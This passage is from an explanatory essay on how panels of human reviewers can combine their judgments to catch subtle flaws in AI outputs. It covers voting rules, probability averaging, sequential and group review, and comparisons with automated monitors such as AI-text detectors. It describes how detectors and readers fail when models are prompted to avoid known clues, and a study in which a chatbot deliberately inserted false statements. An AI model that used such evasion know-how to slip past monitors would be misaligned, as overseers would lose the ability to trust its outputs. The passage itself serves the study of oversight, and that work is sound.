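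Overall accuracy can be misleading here because about 60% of the test pictures showed ordinary moles, so someone who answered "mole" every time would have been right about 60% of the time. When Hasan and colleagues weighted the seven types equally, the best-ranked person scored 69.0%, while plain voting still scored 78.2%. Relying on the best-ranked person instead of voting would therefore have lost the most accuracy on the rare types, which are more like rare flaws than the common types are.

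These gains are modest, even though the conditions were favorable. The participants varied enormously in skill and had together made over 100,000 training judgments. A panel of five trained colleagues would vary less in skill and have far fewer past judgments to learn from. Hasan and colleagues also warn that their logarithmic weights assume judgments are independent, and that participants may have shared cues or biases.

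### Three probabilities and a base rate

Reviewers can also give a probability that an output is flawed. This preserves the difference between slight doubt and near certainty, but the panel then needs a rule for combining the numbers. For example, three reviewers might say 30%, 30% and 60% when the base rate of flawed outputs is 2%.

The obvious method is to take the mean, which gives 40%. Another common method is to average the log odds, which are log(p ÷ (1 − p)) for a probability p, and convert the result back into a probability. This gives 39%. The two methods differ more when someone is nearly certain, because going from 98% to 99.9% changes the log odds a lot but the probability very little.

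An answer near 40% is reasonable if the reviewers share all their evidence. For example, all three may have noticed the same unusual dose in a discharge note and disagree only about how worrying it is. The dose should then count as evidence only once, and the differences between their numbers are noise, which averaging reduces.

Now suppose that each reviewer noticed a different warning sign, and that the signs are independent of each other once it is known whether the output is flawed. A flaw starts with odds of 1 to 49. A reviewer who arrives at 30% has raised those odds to 3 to 7, so their evidence must favor a flaw by a factor of 21. The reviewer who says 60% must have evidence that favors one by a factor of 73.5. All three pieces of evidence count in full, so the combined odds are

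(1 ÷ 49) × 21 × 21 × 73.5 = 661.5,

which is a probability of 99.8%. Each reviewer saw enough to make a very unlikely flaw fairly likely, and together they have seen enough to make it almost certain.

Real reviewers usually fall somewhere in between. One way to express this is to calculate how far each reviewer moved from the base rate in log odds, average those moves, and multiply the average by the number of independent bodies of evidence that the panel seems to have:

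| Independent bodies of evidence | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 1.5 | 79% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

The right rule therefore depends on what the reviewers share, which a panel can't tell from the three numbers. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, similarly advises people who read several briefings to check whether each author brings a different perspective or they all rely on the same evidence. A panel could make this check easier by asking every reviewer to write down the reason for their number.

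The calculation also assumes that the reviewers took the 2% base rate into account. If they instead started from an even chance that each output was flawed, an estimate of 30% means that their evidence points away from a flaw. With independent evidence, the correct answer would then be 0.6% instead of 99.8%. Anyone who asks a panel for probabilities should tell its members the base rate and ask them to start from it.

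### Extremizing

When evidence is partly separate, forecasters often extremize, which means averaging the estimates and then pushing the average away from 50%. The common version raises the odds to a power greater than one, which is the same as multiplying the log odds by that number. With a power of 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why plain averages tend to be too cautious. First, someone whose best estimate is 97% has little room to err upward and plenty of room to err downward, so random errors pull the average toward 50%. This doesn't affect the median, and arguably doesn't affect the mean of the log odds. Second, each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Forecasters who know this sensibly give less extreme probabilities, but the group has more evidence than any one of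 them and should be more confident.

In *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, Satopää and Ungar (2015) make a more general case against averaging. They prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts never behaves like a forecast based on the forecasters' combined information. The average always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, but the correct answer can lie outside that range. For example, the correct answer can be 99.8% when the individual forecasts are 30%, 30% and 60%.

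The direction of the push matters a great deal when flaws are rare. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremizing as moving an average directly away from the prior probability, which here is the base rate. This is more precise than the usual description, which is that extremizing moves an average toward the nearer end of the scale. The average in the example is 39%. Pushing it away from 50% with a power of 2 lowers it to 30%, while pushing it away from 2% by the same factor raises it to 95%. Pushing away from 50% is fine when both answers start out about equally likely, but on rare flaws it would weaken a serious warning.

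A panel can't tell from its forecasts alone how much to extremize them. A 2014 model by Satopää and colleagues, described in Satopää (2014), extremizes the average log odds by an amount fitted with logistic regression, which requires past questions with known answers. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, acknowledges that the method performed well on geopolitical questions but objects that it adds a parameter someone has to choose. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when a panel should instead make the average less extreme. This could be necessary if, for example, the reviewers are overconfident and have all read the same material.

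The objection about choosing how much to extremize seems serious for review panels. A forecasting tournament produces hundreds of answers that can be used to set the amount, but a panel looking for subtle failures may never learn which outputs it was wrong to pass. Without a set of outputs whose flaws are known, reporting the average along with the reviewers' reasons is probably safer than guessing how much to extremize.

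### Estimating skill without the answers

An algorithm that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates both how good each reviewer is and which outputs are flawed, without any reference labels. This sounds circular, but the reviewers' pattern of agreement contains information about both. For flags and passes, it works like this:

1. Give each output a rough starting probability of being flawed, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it.
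2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate each reviewer's rates. The catch rate is the sum of the probabilities for the outputs this reviewer flagged, divided by the sum for all outputs. The false-alarm rate uses the probabilities of being sound in the same way. The average probability over all outputs gives the base rate.
3. Treat those rates as correct and recalculate the probability for each output, starting from the odds implied by the base rate and multiplying by a likelihood ratio for each reviewer's flag or pass.
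4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

With three reviewers in the running example, an output with one flag starts with a probability of 33%. If flags occur in their average numbers, the first round estimates a catch rate of 40%, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% and a base rate of 5.7%, and the output's probability falls to 21%. Further rounds would eventually settle on the true rates and a probability of 6%. But the algorithm depends on outputs that several people flag, and only about 14 of the 1,000 would have two or more flags, so real estimates would be imprecise. It also needs at least three reviewers, because with two, many combinations of rates explain the flags equally well.

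The third step multiplies the reviewers' likelihood ratios, which is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. If reviewers make the same errors, the algorithm wrongly counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Suppose that three of five equally skilled reviewers always adopt the same tool's verdict, while the other two work alone. The tool flags 57 outputs, 8 of them flawed, as one ordinary reviewer would. The three copiers' answers match perfectly, and the algorithm can fit this agreement only by treating the tool's verdict as the truth. It would estimate that the copiers catch every flaw and raise no false alarms. The two independent reviewers would appear to catch 10% of flaws and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs, so they would have almost no influence on the combined verdict. The panel would catch 8 of the 20 flaws, no more than one person working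 alone.

Shared blind spots cause a less noticeable version of the problem. If every reviewer misses a flaw, the flawed output counts as sound, as it also does when a majority vote supplies the reference labels. Methods of this kind also recovered little of the accuracy that Kohli's nine model judges lost by making the same mistakes.

In principle, a model could include the correlations between reviewers, but estimating them requires many outputs judged by the same pairs of reviewers. Even then, two reviewers who miss the same failure give the same judgments as two who correctly pass a sound output, so some reference labels are needed to tell these cases apart.

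### What 1,200 claims showed

*Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of these methods. The researchers asked 376 people to give the probability that each of 1,200 general-knowledge claims was true, with 20 seconds per claim. One claim was that the first handheld digital calculator dates from the 1960s. Half of the claims were true, and an answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%.

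| Method | Accuracy | Gain over plain voting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One person chosen at random | 62% | −8 |
| Plain majority vote | about 70% | |
| Mean probability | 73–75% | 3–5 |
| Mean log odds | 77% | 7 |
| Mean log odds, corrected for each person | 82% | 12 |
| Dawid and Skene's approach, adapted to probabilities | 83% | 13 |

The figures in the last three rows are for 50 or more ratings per claim. The mean probability was right 73% of the time with 10 ratings and 75% with 100. Small groups also benefited somewhat, since the mean log odds beat the mean probability with as few as three ratings per claim.

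The correction in the fifth row adjusts for people who are generally overconfident or who lean toward "true" or "false". Stinson and colleagues estimated it from 600 claims with known answers. It helped only when they fitted it to each person separately rather than to the whole group. The individual correction also reduces the influence of people whose answers carry little information, so it works partly as a skill weight.

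The adapted version of Dawid and Skene's algorithm did just as well without any known answers. It estimates how often each person gives a low, middling or high probability to true claims and to false ones. It beat the original version, which uses only yes-or-no answers, so the probabilities contained useful extra information. But every participant had judged all 1,200 claims, so the algorithm had far more data about each person than most review panels could provide.

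The experiment also suggests that people's evidence partly overlapped. When Stinson and colleagues added everyone's log odds, which treats all the evidence as separate, the combined probabilities were far too confident. When they averaged the log odds, which treats all the evidence as shared, the probabilities were not confident enough. Using about 100 claims with known answers, they could correct the combined probabilities so that, for example, claims rated 80% were true about 80% of the time. A review team could do the same with outputs whose flaws it already knows.

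A plain majority vote among 100 people who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 99% of the time if they erred independently. The actual majority was right about 70% of the time, because many claims misled most people at once. Unlike Kohli's estimate for people, this result doesn't rely on a majority vote to define the right answers, so it is much better evidence that people share mistakes.

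Judging these claims took general knowledge, which is different from careful review. Half of the claims were also true, so a method could ignore the base rate without penalty. The gains in the table therefore don't show how well the same methods would find flaws when only 2% of outputs have them.

### When the majority is wrong

Most of these methods improve on a vote by giving more influence to some people or some answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) introduced the "surprisingly popular" method, which can overrule a majority without any information about who is skilled. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give that answer. The method then selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

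*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania as an example. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who wrongly say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the right answer also expect many others to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. Suppose 60% say yes, but on average people predicted that 75% would. "No" then gets 40% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the method chooses it.

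*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) describes the version for two possible answers, in which the reviewers' average prediction in effect serves as a quorum. In a very large crowd of reviewers like those in the running example, about 40% flag a flawed output and 5% flag a sound one. Nobody knows whether the output is flawed, so each reviewer should predict a share between 5% and 40%, and the quorum falls in that range too. A team that already knows the two rates can set the quorum itself.

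According to MIT, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted votes across tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. Nature Asia reports that the groups had 20 to 50 people, well above the size of a small panel. Among the dermatologists, the method scored best, but Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that the difference was not statistically significant, probably because they were all experts, so their knowledge varied less.

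The method fails if nobody knows the right answer, since an answer that no one gives can't be surprisingly popular. It would therefore miss any flaw that no reviewer sees. It also needs informed people to realize that others will be misled. A reviewer who spots a one-character error in some code may assume that everyone else will see it too, and the correct answer could then turn out to be less popular than predicted.

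The mathematical guarantee also does not cover small panels, because it applies only as the crowd becomes very large. Suppose the reviewers in the running example know their own rates and the base rate, and make sensible predictions. Someone who passes an output should expect about 5% of reviewers to flag it, and someone who flags it should expect about 10%. In a panel of five, one flag is 20% of the votes, well above either prediction. The method would therefore act on any flag, just like the any-of-five rule, and raise the same 222 false alarms. The same would happen in any panel of up to ten people, so asking for predictions would add work without changing any verdicts.

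## Should reviewers work alone, one after another, or together?

Whoever runs a panel has to decide how to collect the reviewers' judgments as well as how to combine them. Reviewers can judge separately, with a rule turning their judgments into a verdict. They can work in sequence, each seeing the previous reviewer's verdict, as when a second nurse checks a drug dose. Or they can discuss the output as a group. The choice affects how independent the reviewers' errors are and how hard each person looks.

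### Two people who can't see each other's marks

Even reviewers who work separately usually know that someone else will check the same output, which could make them careless. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for this in a task modeled on reading mammograms. Sixty people searched 320 noisy images for a hidden letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. A third worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, and that neither would see the other's marks.

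Cymek found no loafing. People in pairs searched for as long and covered as much of each image as people working alone. Solo inspectors found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs found 70.9%. Two independent solo inspectors would have found about 65%. Pairs did better because their members found somewhat more targets than solo inspectors did (50% for first inspectors and 46% for second), though that difference could be due to chance. Two people with those rates would together find 73% if their misses were independent, so the members' misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict. Pairs also raised about twice as many false alarms, 3.0 per pair against 1.6 per solo inspector.

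This is close to the best that a second reviewer can offer, partly because spotting a letter takes no special knowledge and each target was found by several participants. Working separately kept people diligent, but it would not have helped them find a flaw that none of them could recognize.

### When the second reviewer sees the first verdict

In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspector could see the first one's marks. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. Seeing the marks therefore seems to make people search less, but pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

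The effect probably depends on how good the first reviewer appears to be. Cymek describes an earlier experiment on checking a document for errors, which is closer to reviewing AI output than searching images is. The second reader spent less time on the document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already checked it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. A second reviewer may therefore be least careful after a colleague with a good reputation, even though the few errors that colleague misses are the ones that most need catching.

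*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) found a similar drop when the partner was a robot. In the study, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the images, then missed five in the last quarter. People who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people who worked alone.

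Both groups looked over nearly all of each board and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot searched less attentively. The rarity of unmarked defects may explain the result just as well. By the last quarter, people working alone had encountered 72 defects they had to find themselves, while people working after the robot had encountered no unmarked ones. They may have stopped expecting any, like the people who searched luggage for rare weapons.

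In the running example, a drop of that size would lower the second reviewer's catch rate from 40% to about 31% on outputs that the first had passed. The pair would find 11.8 of the 20 flawed outputs instead of 12.8, which is a modest loss. The loss is much larger if the second reviewer reads only what the first flagged, because the pair then can't find more than the 8 flaws the first caught.

### Two people watching one machine

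Sometimes a second person adds nothing measurable. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, first describes how an automated aid affects one person working alone. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks that included watching gauges and reporting their position. Half had an aid that announced events, and the researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed but the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges contradicted them.

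The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89. The students didn't check it even though they thought it missed far more events than it actually did.

If two people each missed 41% of the events that the automation failed to announce, as these students did, and erred independently, both would miss only 17%. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events, and just as likely to follow the automation's wrong instructions. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction but no less likely to miss an unannounced event. This is discouraging for panels, because subtle failures are usually unannounced.

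There are at least two possible reasons why the crews did no better. Each member may have left the checking to the other, as people working at the same time as a partner did in studies of a simulated chemical plant that Cymek describes. In one of those studies, pairs checked no more of the automation's decisions between them than one person did alone. If this was the reason, separate assignments should help. Alternatively, both members may have relied on the same aid and overlooked the same events, in which case separate assignments would help only if at least one person worked without the aid.

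### What happens when people learn each other's answers

Experiments on social influence seem to contradict each other, partly because they let people exchange different kinds of information. The best-known warning comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They put 144 students into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on some questions, every member's answers on others, and nothing about the others' answers on the rest. They could not talk or give reasons.

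When students saw other people's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer had been near the middle of the group's range but was now closer to the edge, and the students became more confident.

The title overstates the harm, as an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use makes clear:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates.

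The variance fell sharply while the error of the group's average hardly changed, so the typical individual's estimate must have improved. But the group's agreement was no longer informative. If five reviewers have read each other's verdicts and all pass an output, their manager can't tell whether five people examined it or only one did.

Later work suggests the result depends on the group. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends on both who influences whom and how the first estimates are distributed.

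### Pairs who share their confidence

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, tested people who could talk freely. Two people watched two very brief displays, one of which contained a patch with slightly higher contrast, and each decided alone which display it was. If they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. Their results fitted a model in which partners tell each other how confident they are and nothing else. Write s₁ and s₂ for the members' sensitivities, meaning how well each can tell the displays apart. The model predicts that the pair's sensitivity is

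(s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2.

Two equally sensitive people should therefore do 41% better together than either does alone. If one is half as sensitive as the other, the pair beats its better member by only 6%. If the weaker member's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 (about 0.41) times the better member's, the pair does worse than the better member alone, because the weaker member's confidence counts for too much.

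The experiments supported this. Fifteen pairs of similar ability did better together than their better members did alone. When the researchers secretly added noise to one partner's display, the average benefit disappeared, and most pairs with a ratio below 0.4 did worse than the better member alone. Partners who talked still gained without ever learning the right answers, but partners who could exchange only their choices gained nothing, even though they learned the right answer after every trial.

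So talking helped because it showed each pair whose judgment to trust on a particular trial. That works only if the more confident person is more likely to be right. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by Asher Koriat in which pairs kept following the more confident member on questions where confidence was misleading, and did worse than individuals. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who failed to fix a silent defect were highly confident that their solution was right. A pair that included such a reviewer would have little reason to follow the member who had doubts.

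If reviewers' confidence is informative, a panel may be able to use it without discussion. *Does interaction matter?* cites a study in which always taking the more confident of two separate answers did better than either member of the pair.

### Small groups that debate

The strongest evidence for discussion comes from Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. They asked 5,180 people at a live event eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on an answer to each, and afterwards everyone answered all eight alone again.

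The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. Second estimates improved much more on questions that the groups had discussed than on the others, where the gain was under 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement.

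But a review panel is usually the size of one or two of these groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five separate estimates, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion had made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups, and the large gains came from averaging across groups. An organization with 20 available reviewers might reasonably form four panels that debate separately, but this result gives an organization with five no reason to prefer debate to averaging.

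Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to overseeing AI in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants read a written debate in which two copies of an AI model defended opposite claims about an unfamiliar scientific topic, then judged which claim was true. Some then discussed the debate in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Majority votes on separate judgments were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. These differences are small, and Carro and colleagues call their group results preliminary. Group members were all non-experts who had read the same debate, so probably few had anything new to tell the others.

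Expecting to talk may even affect a person's first answer. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* reports an error rate of 33.7% for pair members' first responses in a visual-search experiment, made before they communicated. People working alone in two similar experiments had error rates of 18.5% and 22.6%. Because these were different experiments, something other than the pairing could explain the gap.

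### When talk finds the error and when it buries it

Discussion is most useful when one member can show the others that an output is wrong. A reviewer who suspects a bug in the class-times function can run it on two classes that meet back to back, and everyone can see that it merges them. A clinician can open the patient's record and point to the missing blood test. The others don't have to rely on the reviewer's confidence, so one reviewer can persuade a panel of five even if the other four had passed the output.

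Without such a demonstration, people tend to go by who is confident and how many are on each side. This is dangerous for subtle failures because the person who notices one is usually in the minority. Suppose five independent reviewers judge the 1,000 outputs in the running example. At least one of them flags 18.4 of the 20 flawed outputs, but 12.1 of those are flagged by only one or two reviewers. If the minority always gives way in discussion, the panel catches 6.3 flawed outputs, the same as a simple majority vote. If the panel instead examines every flagged output and judges 90% of them correctly, it catches 16.6 flawed outputs and is left with 22 false alarms. Requiring two flags out of five produces the same number of false alarms but catches only 13.3 flawed outputs. Examining every flagged output catches more, but the panel would have to review about 240 outputs.

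When AI judges deliberate, a correct minority can give up its answer. Carro and colleagues had seven copies of one model deliberate, and judges in the minority gave up a right answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with minority judges giving up a right answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. These results are weak evidence about people because the researchers had instructed the judges to start from particular beliefs. Requiring three copies of a model to reach consensus also lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%, which is a good reason to be wary of requiring a human panel to agree.

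### Delphi as a compromise

The Delphi procedure is meant to let experts exchange reasons without social pressure. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, including Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, developed it in the 1950s. A coordinator asks each expert for an answer and the reasons behind it. The coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again in private. After two or three rounds, the coordinator usually takes the median as the group's answer. The experts don't have to agree, defend a position in public or openly contradict a superior.

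In a 1999 review of the research, Gene Rowe and George Wright concluded that Delphi groups generally did better than both averages of separate answers and ordinary discussion groups. They found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues resembles a Delphi exercise in which participants don't share their reasons. The groups' estimates converged but didn't become more accurate. A coordinator who reports only that "four of five reviewers passed this" would risk the same result. It is more useful to tell reviewers what the alleged error is and where to find it, and better to leave out the vote count.

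### The EU's two-person rule

The EU AI Act requires separate human checks for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies a person by comparing, for example, a face on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody using such a system may act on an identification unless at least two competent, trained and authorized people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm someone's claimed identity, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner.

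The exception is broad because it covers some of the main uses of the technology. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 moved the date for this class of system to 2 December 2027.

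The Act doesn't define "separately". Its preamble says that one of the two people may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. An organization might therefore think it complies if a second officer sees "confirmed by first officer" and clicks the same button.

The evidence favors having the second reviewer record a verdict before seeing the first one. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 60% of false matches, as in the running example. If the two judge independently, both will confirm 36% of false matches. If the second copies the first half the time, that figure rises to 48%, and if the second always copies, it is 60%, the same as with one reviewer. Unless the software hides the first verdict until the second is recorded, no one can tell from two logged clicks whether the reviewers judged independently.

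Even this would separate the two people only from each other, because both would still start from the match the system proposed, like the flight crews who shared an automated aid. A false match from a large database is also likely to be a lookalike, which could easily fool both people. Hiding the system's confidence score and mixing in pairs of faces known not to match might keep them more alert.

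### An order of steps

For panels that look for subtle errors, the evidence favors having reviewers judge separately first and then hold a limited exchange. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for clinicians whose ratings are the standard for testing an AI judge. None of the experiments above tested the following sequence as a whole.

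1. Before anyone reads an output, the organizer writes down what counts as a flaw, how many flags the panel needs, and how it will settle disagreements.
2. Each reviewer judges alone, with the source material but without anyone else's verdict, including an automated monitor's. They record a verdict, a probability and the evidence for any flag.
3. The organizer saves these first verdicts, because they are the only ones that show how independent the reviewers were.
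4. If reviewers disagree about an output, the organizer sends them the alleged error and the evidence for it, without names or vote counts.
5. Someone tries to demonstrate the error by running the code or opening the record. If the demonstration succeeds, the output counts as flawed even if only one person noticed.
6. If the matter is still open, the reviewers discuss it briefly and then vote again in private. The panel applies the flagging threshold it chose at the start and does not press for consensus.
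7. Someone who hasn't seen the verdicts reviews a random sample of the outputs that everyone passed, since a panel that discusses only its disagreements will never reopen a mistake that all its members made.

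## Where have panels beaten automated monitors, and where have they lost?

Even a well-run panel can do worse than an automated monitor. Few studies have had people and software judge the same items, and the results vary widely by task. In a 2025 test, a panel of experienced readers beat nearly every detector at recognizing AI-written articles. In a 2026 test, a language model found about three times the share of errors in medical answers that a typical human annotator found.

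### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid five people to decide whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 nonfiction articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and the researchers had a language model write a counterpart to each from the same title and subtitle. AI authorship isn't a flaw in itself, but the researchers knew the right answer for every article. The readers worked alone, explained every verdict and never learned whether they had been right.

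The articles came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI half of the first batch, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI half of the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. For the fourth, the researchers used OpenAI's o1-pro, which reasons at length before it answers. They then paid the readers to list the clues they looked for. For the fifth, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid those clues.

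The majority verdict was wrong on one article out of 300:

| Reader or detector | AI articles caught | Caught in the fifth batch | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| Reader 2 | 88.0% | 86.7% | 12.0% |
| Reader 3 | 59.3% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Reader 4 | 97.3% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Reader 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority of the five | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
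| Pangram, mode for disguised text | 99.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Pangram, ordinary mode | 98.0% | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars (open source) | 66.7% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

The panel's lead over Pangram, the best software, is too small to mean much: the panel made one error, while Pangram made five in one mode and six in the other. The panel's advantage over GPTZero, which made 23 errors, is clear.

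Reader 3 caught 26, 30 and 28 of the 30 AI articles in the first three batches, then 5 in the fourth and none in the fifth. This reader had started treating contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Anyone relying on Reader 3 alone after the first three batches would have had no warning. The majority still judged all 60 articles in the last batch correctly, because the other four readers each caught at least 26 of the 30 o1-pro articles.

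If the five readers had erred independently at their measured rates in each batch, the majority would have missed about 1.2 of the 150 AI articles, and it missed one. That is too few errors to measure a correlation, but there is no sign of the heavy overlap that Kohli found among language models. The readers' explanations suggest that this is because they looked for different clues. Reader 1 noticed that the models kept using the same names for invented people (an Emily or a Sarah appeared in well over half of the GPT-4o and Claude articles). Reader 4 looked at the flow of the article and whether its details were specific, and Reader 5 at whether the quotations sounded natural. The panel missed the one article because three readers were relying mainly on vocabulary and sentence structure, and neither showed that the article was AI-written.

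Majority voting suited these readers because, unlike the reviewers in the running example, they were usually right about both AI and human articles. On average, they caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6% of the human ones. A panel that acted on any single flag would have wrongly flagged at least 24 of the 150 human articles.

### How the researchers chose the five

Russell and colleagues began with five people, four of whom rarely or never used language models for writing. Those four caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 52% of the human ones. That is close to guessing, but their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The fifth person edited AI-generated text every day and was almost always right.

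To find more people like the fifth, the researchers then recruited ten who edited or wrote professionally and often used language models, and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had misjudged. Five of the ten got at least four right. Four of those five then judged at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first batch correctly and joined the panel.

The panel therefore consisted of the best five of 15 candidates, and the first batch served partly to select them. Leaving that batch out hardly changes the result, since the panel made one error on the other 240 articles. But the result shows what carefully selected readers can do, which is what Russell and colleagues set out to measure. Voting could not have replaced the selection. If five people like the original four made errors independently, their majority would catch 62% of AI articles and wrongly flag 54% of human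 ones.

Later studies of people confirm that accuracy depends heavily on who is reading. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 participants, who could not tell AI text from human text. Wang, Xing and colleagues report in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* that 19 annotators averaged 87.6% accuracy across 16 datasets in nine languages. In *TURING* (2026), two detection tools reached 88% accuracy, clearly above the human annotators on the same texts. These figures don't show how accurate a panel's combined verdict would have been.

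### How detectors have changed since

Detectors now do very well on ordinary AI text. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on passages by three leading models. When the prompt was a few plain words, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models first read five passages by a particular author and imitated that author's style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

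Detectors can fail much more often on text from a new model. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and on rewrites of them by 23 model versions. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 original abstracts, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5's rewrites to 79.8% for those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. *SnapJudge* (2026) found a similar weakness in mathematical text, where a later version of Pangram labeled at most a quarter of the passages by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed.

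Much the same happened to Reader 3, who relied on clues that were no longer present in a new model's output. Nakajima and Mizuno also tried a remedy that resembles a panel. They trained 23 detectors, one for each model version, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. This caught 98.6% of the Muse-Glimmer abstracts but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human ones, although each detector alone wrongly flagged about 1%. Independent detectors would have wrongly flagged 21%, so these detectors' false alarms overlapped. Most of the variety came from detectors for older models, and before the Muse-Glimmer detector was added, the other 22 together missed 17.8% of that model's abstracts.

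General-purpose models have also become good detectors. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o and o1 caught at most 20% of the AI articles in the fifth batch, even with a guidebook based on the readers' clues. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a simple prompt and a single text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written documents, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged 1 of 9,687 human documents. The newer models also gave reasons and quoted evidence, an ability that had been one of the main arguments for using people.

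The 2025 result therefore doesn't show how a panel would compare with software today. Detectors have improved on most text, but the models that write it have changed too, and five readers who learned their clues from GPT-4o might have to learn new ones.

### Errors in medical answers

Recognizing an AI-written article takes an overall judgment based on evidence in almost every paragraph, while a factual error is often a single phrase in an otherwise correct answer. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied such errors in 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They had told the chatbot to insert a false statement in 140 of the answers.

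Eight medical professionals, six students training for medical careers and six AI researchers annotated the answers section by section. Most answers had between two and eight annotators. GPT-5 then judged the same sections. Of the 1,741 sections that contained claims and had at least two annotators, the annotators disagreed on 402 and unanimously reported an error in only six.

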